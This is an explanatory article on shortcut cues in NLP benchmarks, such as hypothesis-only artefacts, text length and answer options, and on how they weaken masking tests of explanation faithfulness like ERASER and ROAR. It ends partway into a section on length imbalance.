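# Length, class-balance and partial-input shortcuts in NLP benchmarks, and what they do to masking tests of explanations

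## What are benchmark shortcuts and masking tests?

A benchmark shortcut is a feature of a dataset that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test. A masking test checks an explanation of a language model's prediction by hiding the words the explanation identifies as important and measuring how far the model's performance falls. If masking leaves a shortcut in place and the model can still get the answer from it, performance stays high whether the explanation was good or bad.

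Benchmark shortcuts and masking tests both involve text classification, in which a model reads a text and picks one label from a fixed list. Some tasks use a single text. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), for example, the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Other tasks use two texts, such as a question and a passage, or a claim and the evidence for it.

The most common two-text task in this literature is natural language inference (NLI). The model gets a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from the annotation guidelines of SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million such pairs. The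 premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In NLI, many shortcuts come from the way people wrote the data. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. People who do this hundreds of times fall into habits, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction or adding a purpose ("to catch a stick") to make a neutral sentence. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts, and found them strong enough for a simple classifier to label about two thirds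 of SNLI correctly without seeing the premise. The guidelines may have contributed, since "animals" and "outdoors", both in the sample entailment above, are typical of entailed hypotheses throughout the dataset.

Three shortcuts matter most for masking tests:

- A predictive secondary sequence. In two-text tasks, testers usually hide words in only one of the texts. The other one, which stays visible, is the secondary sequence. In SNLI it is the hypothesis, which is exactly where the artefacts are.
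- Text length. If texts with one label tend to run longer than the rest, as neutral hypotheses do in SNLI, a model can use the number of tokens as evidence.
- Unbalanced classes. If 80% of the examples carry the same label, a model that always answers with that label is right 80% of the time. This score is the majority-class baseline.

Researchers first noticed these problems in small models, but they persist in large ones. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from NLI test items and tested eight large language models and some older fine-tuned models on the remaining text. On MNLI, which crowd workers wrote in much the same way as SNLI, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its margin over chance. On ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, the same systems kept only 14–29%. The one model that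 reasoned before answering showed a much smaller gap between the two benchmarks, though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

Models may have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MNLI's style (50–75%) than on pairs written to avoid the known cues (37–57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested. The new set is small, and a single volunteer labelled most of it, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the reversal is hard to explain by memorisation, and how much performance the models keep seems to depend a lot on which words are removed.

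### Explanations, and what makes one faithful

An importance measure is a method that scores each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) by how much it mattered to a prediction. Four of them recur in this literature:

- Attention takes the weights that some networks compute internally when they combine the tokens of a text into one summary.
- The gradient is the rate at which the model's output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly.
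- Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input.
- Leave-one-out hides each token in turn and records how much the output changes.

These measures often disagree about the same text, so they cannot all be right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue against choosing between them by asking people which explanation looks best. That tests whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, rather than whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

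Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, because they would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails.

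A test that doesn't rely on human judgement has to use the model itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys importance measures and points out that the several ways of doing this are not equivalent. Masking tests are among the methods that remove parts of the input and check how the model responds.

### The erasure principle

Masking tests go back to work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, started from heatmaps that marked the parts of a picture most relevant to a classifier's decision. They replaced small squares of the picture with random pixels, starting with the most relevant squares, and tracked the fall in the classifier's score. Then they repeated the test with the squares in random order. The erasure principle is that if the heatmap has found what the classifier uses, the score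 should fall faster when the most relevant squares are replaced first than when the order is random.

The comparison with random order matters because almost any damage to an input lowers the score a little. On one of Samek and colleagues' three image datasets, a gradient-based heatmap did worse than random order.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the principle into two scores for text. Let x be the full text, r the tokens that the explanation selects, and j the label that the model predicts from the full text. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to that label. Then:

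comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is positive. Without the selected words its confidence drops to 60%, and with only the selected words it is 90%. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, since the model needed those words, and low sufficiency, since those words were nearly enough. (The second name is confusing: a lower "sufficiency" means that the words suffice better.)

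When a measure scores every token, the evaluator has to decide how many count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. On a version of SNLI, the importance measure LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.437. Attention scored 0.105, only slightly better than the 0.081 for random tokens. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both still in common use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for instance, applies them to large language models after removing some of their attention layers.

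### A masking test on one sentence

Comprehensiveness concerns the model's confidence in its own prediction. Most other masking tests in this literature mask more and more tokens and track accuracy, or a similar score against the correct labels, over a whole test set. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." This has ten tokens, counting the two full stops, so masking 10% of it means masking one token.

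1. The importance measure ranks the ten tokens. Say that "great" comes first.
2. The tester replaces "great" with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. The same happens to the top 10% of tokens in every other text in the dataset.
3. The tester measures the model's performance on the masked texts.
4. The tester masks another 10% and measures again, and continues until nothing is left to mask.

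Plotting performance against the share of tokens masked gives a curve for the importance measure. A second run, which masks tokens at random, gives the random curve. If the measure's curve lies clearly below the random curve, the measure is to some degree faithful, because masking the tokens it ranks as most important lowers performance more than masking random ones.

In tasks with two texts, "nothing left to mask" means that the main text is fully masked. Madsen and colleagues mask only that text, because the attention weights in one of their models do not cover the other, and they wanted to treat all measures alike. In SNLI, they gradually mask the premise and leave the whole hypothesis visible throughout.

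### Why ROAR retrains the model

A drop in performance in step 3 need not come from missing information. A model trained on complete sentences may do badly on a sentence full of mask tokens simply because the sentence is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier scored 76.68% on clean pictures, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new model trained on pictures with the same damage scored 63.53%, so most of the information was evidently still in the pictures, but the original model could not use it.

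Their remedy is Remove and Retrain (ROAR). At each masking level, they mask the training and test sets according to the importance measure, train a new model from scratch on the masked training set, and score it on the masked test set. They repeat the training five times to average out chance variation.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They tested a ranking that deliberately put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features, or 75% of the total.

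Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls, the cause is clearly the replacement of the tokens. They worry that the model's response to unfamiliar input depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word turns every input into the same mask token, about which the training data contained no information. An explanation based on the model's reaction to that token reveals little about what the model learned.

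Retraining has its own drawbacks. The tester trains a new model for every masking level, so the model being scored is not the one that produced the explanation. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results therefore describe a type of model on a dataset, not a single trained model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by including masked texts when they first fine-tune the model.

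### Why Recursive ROAR ranks the tokens again

Retraining also worsens a second problem, redundancy between words. In the film-review sentence, either "great" or "really liked it" is enough to reveal the sentiment. If a model relies entirely on "great", a faithful measure ranks "great" first and gives "liked" a low score. But when the tester masks "great" and retrains, the new model learns to use "liked" instead, so performance hardly changes even though the explanation of the original model was correct.

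For this reason, a fall in performance under ROAR is good evidence for an importance measure, but if performance doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous. Either the measure picked useless tokens or the text contained the same information twice. Madsen and colleagues' solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the importance scores after each round, using the newly trained model and the partly masked text. Tokens already masked stay masked. In the table below, ■ is the mask token, and the right-hand column assumes that the new model has switched to using "liked".

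| Tokens masked | ROAR: one ranking throughout | Recursive ROAR: new ranking each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The movie is great. I really liked it. | The movie is great. I really liked it. |
| 10% | The movie is ■. I really liked it. | The movie is ■. I really liked it. |
| 20% | The ■ is ■. I really liked it. | The movie is ■. I really ■ it. |

On one real dataset, where the task is to determine from hospital records whether a patient has diabetes, the gradient measure looked faithful only under Recursive ROAR. The records average about 2,200 tokens and contain a lot of repetition.

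The fix is only partial, because 10% of a long text is many tokens, and redundant ones can be missed within a single round. Madsen and colleagues checked this by masking one token per round. On the diabetes records, masking ten tokens one by one according to integrated gradients reduced the performance of the language model RoBERTa to 55%, while masking about 51 tokens in a single round left it at 65%.

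### Why testers mask tokens and do not delete them

A tester could also delete the important words and join the remaining text. DeYoung and colleagues delete tokens this way, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses mask tokens to compute versions of the same two scores, so scores with the same name are not always comparable.

The choice of removal method affects how strange the input looks to the model. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared how much accuracy fell. For models with ordinary training, it fell least when the tokens were replaced with a mask token or the network was told to ignore their positions. For RoBERTa on film-review sentences, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than ignoring the positions did. The differences almost disappeared once the models had trained on texts with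 missing tokens.

Madsen and colleagues also prefer the mask token because it preserves the length of the text. Length can carry information, but no importance measure scores it because it does not belong to any one token. If testers deleted words instead, each step would change both the length and the wording, and they could not tell which change had affected the model's score. However, a model can still use length when every token is masked, so if length predicts the label, that shortcut remains available throughout the test.

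The model can use the visible hypothesis for just as long, and it can still guess the most common label. Together, these shortcuts put a floor under its score. Apart from chance variation in training, all masking curves share the same starting score, with nothing hidden, and the same final score, with everything maskable hidden. An importance measure can only affect the path in between. Suppose a model scores 90% on full texts and 50% on fully masked ones. The curve for a good measure can then fall well below the random curve within that 40-point range. If shortcuts hold the fully masked score at 80%, the range is only ten points, and random masking also lowers the score, which leaves less room for a gap.

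Madsen and colleagues divide by the available room in their summary score, RACU, but concede that this breaks down as the room approaches zero. They note that if length alone predicts the label, then in principle no token is important and the test cannot evaluate the explanation. Most benchmarks fall short of that extreme, which makes their results harder to interpret. On the second benchmark above, a fall of three points could mean either that the measure picked the wrong words or that it picked the right ones and the model could still predict the label without them.

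## How much can a model predict from half of a sentence pair?

On SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis gets about 70% of the labels right, roughly twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A masking test that hides only premise words leaves all of this information in place, even at the last masking level.

Researchers measure the effect with a partial-input baseline, a model trained on only part of each input. They delete the premise from every training and test example, then train and test a new model on the hypotheses alone. Because the model is trained only on hypotheses, the test examples are not out-of-distribution for it. If it beats the majority-class baseline, the hypothesis must carry information about the label. Masking every premise token instead has nearly the same effect and gives a score of 71% on SNLI.

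### How the cues get into the hypotheses

SNLI's premises are captions of photographs on Flickr. MultiNLI (MNLI) has the same design, but its premises come from a wider range of text, including fiction, personal letters, telephone conversations and a report on 9/11.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier, on the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, so it has little capacity for inference. It still scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the majority-class baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set from the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from different kinds, against baselines of about 35%. The small difference between the two scores suggests that the cues come mostly from the workers' habits and only slightly from the subject matter.

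To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means no association. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, which a word reaches when it appears with only one label.

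A word that occurs only once in the dataset also reaches that maximum, so the researchers first added 100 to the raw counts. If a word occurs five times, always in contradictions, its adjusted counts are 105, 100 and 100, which makes it look almost neutral. A word that occurs 5,000 times, with 4,500 in contradictions and the rest split evenly between the other two classes, still has 87% of its adjusted count in contradictions. The adjustment therefore moves words that are both common and concentrated in one class to the top of the list.

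These words reveal how the workers went about the task:

- For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and men and women with "person" or "human".
- For neutral hypotheses, they added plausible details that the premise didn't mention. Typical words are "tall", "sad", "popular", "favorite" and "because".
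- For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or chose something incompatible with most photographs. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" probably ranks high because so many of the pictures show dogs.

Even the words that best predict the label are fairly rare, so fastText's score must come from many different writing habits. Deleting a short list of words would not remove the shortcut.

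### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into those that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise (Easy) and those it had got wrong (Hard). They trained three strong NLI models on full pairs and scored them on each part. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), got 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's same-genre test set, it got 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. The other two models had similar gaps between Easy and Hard.

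Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with this, but DIIN's 72.7% on the Hard examples is surprisingly high. FastText gets every Hard example wrong by definition, so a model that used exactly the same cues would get almost none of them right. DIIN must therefore have used the premise a lot. Some Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, such as a debatable label, which would widen the gap even if the models used no shortcut.

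Gururangan and colleagues warn against throwing out the Easy examples and training only on the Hard ones. If you remove the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new cue against contradiction. Filtering also removes useful knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Because the fault is in the distribution rather than in any individual example, they suggest balancing the telltale words across labels, or flagging overused tricks while the workers are still writing.

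### Which datasets have the problem

In parallel, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten NLI datasets. Their model was a neural network, InferSent, with its premise half removed. It clearly beat the majority-class baseline on these six:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority class | Difference |
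|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% | 34.7 |
| SPR | Templates applied to an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21.1 |
| MNLI (development set) | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation, then human labels | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5.4 |
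| FN+ | Automatic replacement of words by paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% | 3.6 |

On the other four, the model did no better than always giving the most common label. The two datasets with crowd-written hypotheses show large effects, which fits the explanation based on workers' habits. SPR doesn't fit that explanation, and the hypothesis-only model's score on it beat the best published result (80.6%) for models with access to the premise.

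SPR's hypotheses attribute a property to something in a sentence, for example that experts were sentient, or that a campaign was. Anyone can judge these two examples without reading the sentence. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because the model is using a regularity of the real world. In FN+ the cue was probably grammar. Automatic replacement produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", mostly in pairs labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly. Only 20% of the 50 labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88% of the 50 labelled "entailed".

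The distinction between real knowledge and sloppy data matters for judging a benchmark. It makes little difference to a masking test, which depends only on whether the label can still be recovered from the visible text.

### When language models write the hypotheses

Many new datasets rely on language models, which are cheaper than crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) tested whether hypotheses written by models contain fewer cues to the label than those written by crowd workers. GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B each received the instructions given to SNLI's workers and wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises and all of its development premises. This produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

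The researchers labelled 300 pairs from each set by hand to see whether the hypotheses matched their intended labels. They agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, after agreeing with 77% of its labels.

Then they trained the language model BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same premises, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, whose labels were also the most accurate.

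The main reason seems to be repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. With one contradiction per premise, that is over a fifth of them. Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Some cues came from the instructions. The words "sitting" and "couch" signal contradiction in Mistral's data, and both appear in the instructions' sample contradiction about pets on a couch.

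The models' hypotheses also contain cues similar to those in human-written ones. A BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human-written ones. The same cues were much more reliable in GPT-4's hypotheses, probably because one model wrote them all, whereas the writers in a crowd have somewhat different habits. All three models date from 2023 and nobody filtered their output, so newer models with better prompts might produce fewer of these cues. But a dataset builder would need to check this, since accurate labels evidently don't guarantee that a dataset is free of them.

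### Answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone

Multiple-choice items also have two parts, the question and the options, and a model can try to pick the answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had a training set, they used it. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

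| Benchmark | Options per question | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the number per question from four to ten. This lowered chance accuracy from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly. As with the NLI hypotheses, machine-written text seems easy to recognize.

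Attempts to remove these shortcuts have only partly worked. Other researchers had shown that picking the odd one out worked well on the first version of TruthfulQA. The second version, released later, has only one wrong option per question, which rules out that trick, but the fine-tuned model still scored 83% by using other differences between right and wrong options. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of the benchmark HellaSwag, selected partly because models did worse on it when prompted with the options alone. After fine-tuning, the options-only score was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so the cleaning had removed cues that models use when prompted but left others that they can learn through fine-tuning.

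Fine-tuning estimates how much the options reveal to a model that has had the chance to learn the benchmark's patterns, while prompting shows what a model does with the options without that training. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning but only 23% when prompted.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 large language models on the options alone, using 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. When answering immediately, three of the weaker models did about as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it. Reasoning first improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 model-benchmark combinations, compared with at least 25 when the question was included.

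The written reasoning gives some idea of how the models did it. Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 reasoning traces from three models by strategy. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or guessed what the question had been. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly. Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers.

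Some of a good options-only score reflects knowledge that the questions were supposed to test, so a good score doesn't always mean that the benchmark is badly made. This evidence is limited because a reasoning trace may not accurately describe how the model chose, although these traces passed three standard checks. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes two controls. The first ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. It scores 28.09% on 3,842 test questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A language model trained on the options might score higher, since this control only counts past answers. The second control pairs each question with the options from a different one. A model that relies on the question should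 then drop to chance. Unlike an options-only baseline, this control tests the model that people intend to use.

### Whether full-input models use the cue

A partial-input score measures how predictable a dataset's labels are from part of the input. It doesn't show that models trained on full pairs get their answers the same way, because the partial-input model is a different model that had only the cue to learn from.

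Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on full pairs ignore the premise. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model RoBERTa on SNLI, one on hypotheses alone (70% accuracy) and one on full pairs (91%). They then took test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was.

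In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox through a green field, which makes the hypothesis a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

They made 300 such edits for SNLI, 50 for each possible change of label, and another 300 for a related task, in which a model judges whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. The full-input RoBERTa got 75–76% right on the related task. On SNLI it got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six label changes, but only 42% for neutral to entailment. A bag-of-words model with access to the full pairs got only 16% of the SNLI edits right, so simple word cues can't explain RoBERTa's success.

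The paper's title slightly overstates these results. RoBERTa clearly uses the premise, but its average on the SNLI edits is about 73%, well below its usual 91%. The 42% also looks like what you would expect if details typical of neutral hypotheses were still biasing the model towards "neutral", though the figure is rough because it comes from only 50 examples. Srikanth and Rudinger say that artefacts sometimes outweigh the premise.

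Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the hand-written edits with an automatic test. They take an example that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction, replace its premise with one from another example chosen at random, and check whether the model changes its answer. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right answer is now "neutral". They call the share of changed answers the model's attentiveness.

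They considered giving the full-input model the hypothesis with no premise, but rejected this because the input would be out-of-distribution. A random premise is at least a normal sentence.

The results varied widely by dataset. On RTE, a small NLI dataset where a hypothesis-only model gains about 10 points over the majority-class baseline, models changed their answers 97–100% of the time. On MNLI, where the gain was up to 26 points, attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82%. On reading comprehension, the partial-input baseline gained 32 to 71 points, yet the full-input models had attentiveness above 95%. A strong partial-input cue therefore didn't reliably predict inattentive models, although models were attentive in nearly every case where the cue was weak.

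Adding worked examples to the prompt could also make things worse. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MNLI pairs with no examples, but on only 62% with three per label, even though its ordinary accuracy improved.

Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs they inspected. SNLI's captions describe similar scenes, and its annotators assumed that "a man" in both sentences was the same man. The best evidence here for SNLI is therefore Srikanth and Rudinger's, which indicates that the model uses the premise and the cue together.

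This creates the same redundancy problem for masking tests that retrain the model as "great" and "really liked it" did, except that the tester never masks the second source of information. Even if the original model relied on the premise, a retrained one can use the hypothesis instead.

### Why a failed baseline doesn't mean clean data

The opposite inference fails too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built versions of SNLI that were trivial to solve but in which the baselines found nothing. In one, they put a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

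| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word occurs with all three labels, so neither half of the pair helps predict the label on its own. A model with both halves can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

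Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had missed. One of these has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise word "camera". A person would learn almost nothing from that word, but the similar training examples with "camera" in the premise are mostly about children smiling at one, so the model correctly answers "contradiction".

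It is debatable whether this is an artefact or just a reasonable guess about photographs, but either way it affects how to read a masking curve. The hypothesis-only score is the floor when the whole premise is hidden, and leaving a single noun visible can add another four or five points.

Feng and colleagues also point to SWAG, a benchmark whose builders chose its wrong answers to fool a set of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT, given the full input, solved it easily, so screening with weak baselines may only guarantee that a dataset is too hard for those baselines.

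### Training models to ignore the cue

Debiasing methods change the training but leave the data as they are. A tester using them in a masking test with retraining would therefore have to reapply them at every masking level, or each new model could learn the cue.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from the idea that a model should be able to predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y. No cue in the hypothesis can help much with that. Predicting whole sentences is impractical, but Bayes' rule turns the goal into something simpler:

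log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

They treat the middle term as constant because they assume that premises and hypotheses are unrelated if you ignore the label. This leaves the usual NLI training objective, predicting the label from the pair, minus a penalty for how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

In practice, this is done through adversarial training. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the encoder's representation of the hypothesis, while the encoder learns to make that classifier fail.

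Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI with this method and tested it on 12 other test sets. It beat ordinary training on nine of them, by 6.5 points on SPR and by less than two points on the other eight. Accuracy on SNLI itself fell by an average of 1.1 points. On Gururangan and colleagues' Hard examples, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%, though one might have expected the clearest gain there. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that those examples still contain cues of their own, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned they might. A stronger penalty gave larger gains on some other datasets (11 points on SICK) and a bigger loss on the Hard examples.

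In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) improved adversarial training by first searching the hypotheses for short patterns that usually went with one label. For example, 85% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. Their hard test examples are those where every such pattern points to the wrong label, and InferSent got 58.9% of these right after normal training. Plain adversarial training raised this to 59.9%. Giving extra weight to the examples with known patterns, and adjusting that weight during training, raised it to 67.3%. Overall accuracy dropped from 84.5% to 80.9%, mainly because the model did much worse on the easy examples.

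Liu and colleagues also tried the filtering that Gururangan and colleagues had advised against. To address the warning, they removed examples by multi-word pattern, such as "There are no", so that "no" would keep more of its normal uses. When trained on the 44% of SNLI that remained under one setting, InferSent scored 61.5% on the hard examples, compared with 56.0% when trained on a random sample of the same size. Filtering therefore helped, but these scores come from full-input models, so they don't show whether the filtered data contain new cues.

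The larger gain came from better models. RoBERTa, with no debiasing at all, scored 75.8% on the same hard examples and 91.7% overall.

Elazar and colleagues report the largest improvement. They added pairs with swapped premises, labelled "neutral", to MNLI's training data. The attentiveness of the language model T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. But the test uses the same kind of pairs, and a model can pass it by noticing that two sentences share no words. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass this way and still fail elsewhere.

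Another method, the product of experts, multiplies the probabilities from a fixed hypothesis-only model by those from the main model during training, and trains the main model to make the combined prediction correct. When the hypothesis alone reveals the label, the main model has little to add, so it learns mostly from the other examples. At test time, the main model makes predictions on its own.

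In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) uses "product of experts" for a simpler scheme, which gives less weight to training examples on which a hypothesis-only model is confident. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of test examples on which the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

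This is weak evidence. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, and only the lower figure fits the reported agreement between the models. If one model is right on 89.1% of examples and the other on 57.7%, both must be right on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement. The comparison of debiasing strengths is a simulation. With the lower figure, a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, so the reported drop is about as large as one could hope for. However, the result would need a cleaner replication before anyone relied on it.

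## When does the length of a text give away its label?

In SNLI, the length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. The three labels are almost equally common, so at these extremes length raises the chance of a correct guess from about a third to about half. Length helps less for hypotheses of 6 to 11 tokens, so it is a much weaker cue overall than the hypothesis's words, which fastText used to predict 67% of the labels correctly.

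The workers' habits are again the likely cause. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. But more than 90% of entailments contain a word that isn't in the premise, so deletion can't be the whole explanation. Workers probably also made neutral hypotheses longer by adding details and purposes.

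Length predicts the label less well in MultiNLI, possibly because its more varied source texts add differences in length unrelated to the label.

### Training on classes with separate lengths

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, found a stronger version of the problem in insurance files. They wanted to warn analysts early about very costly claims, but the files on those claims differed in length from ordinary ones, which interfered with their models. To study the effect on public data, they created the length imbalance artificially.

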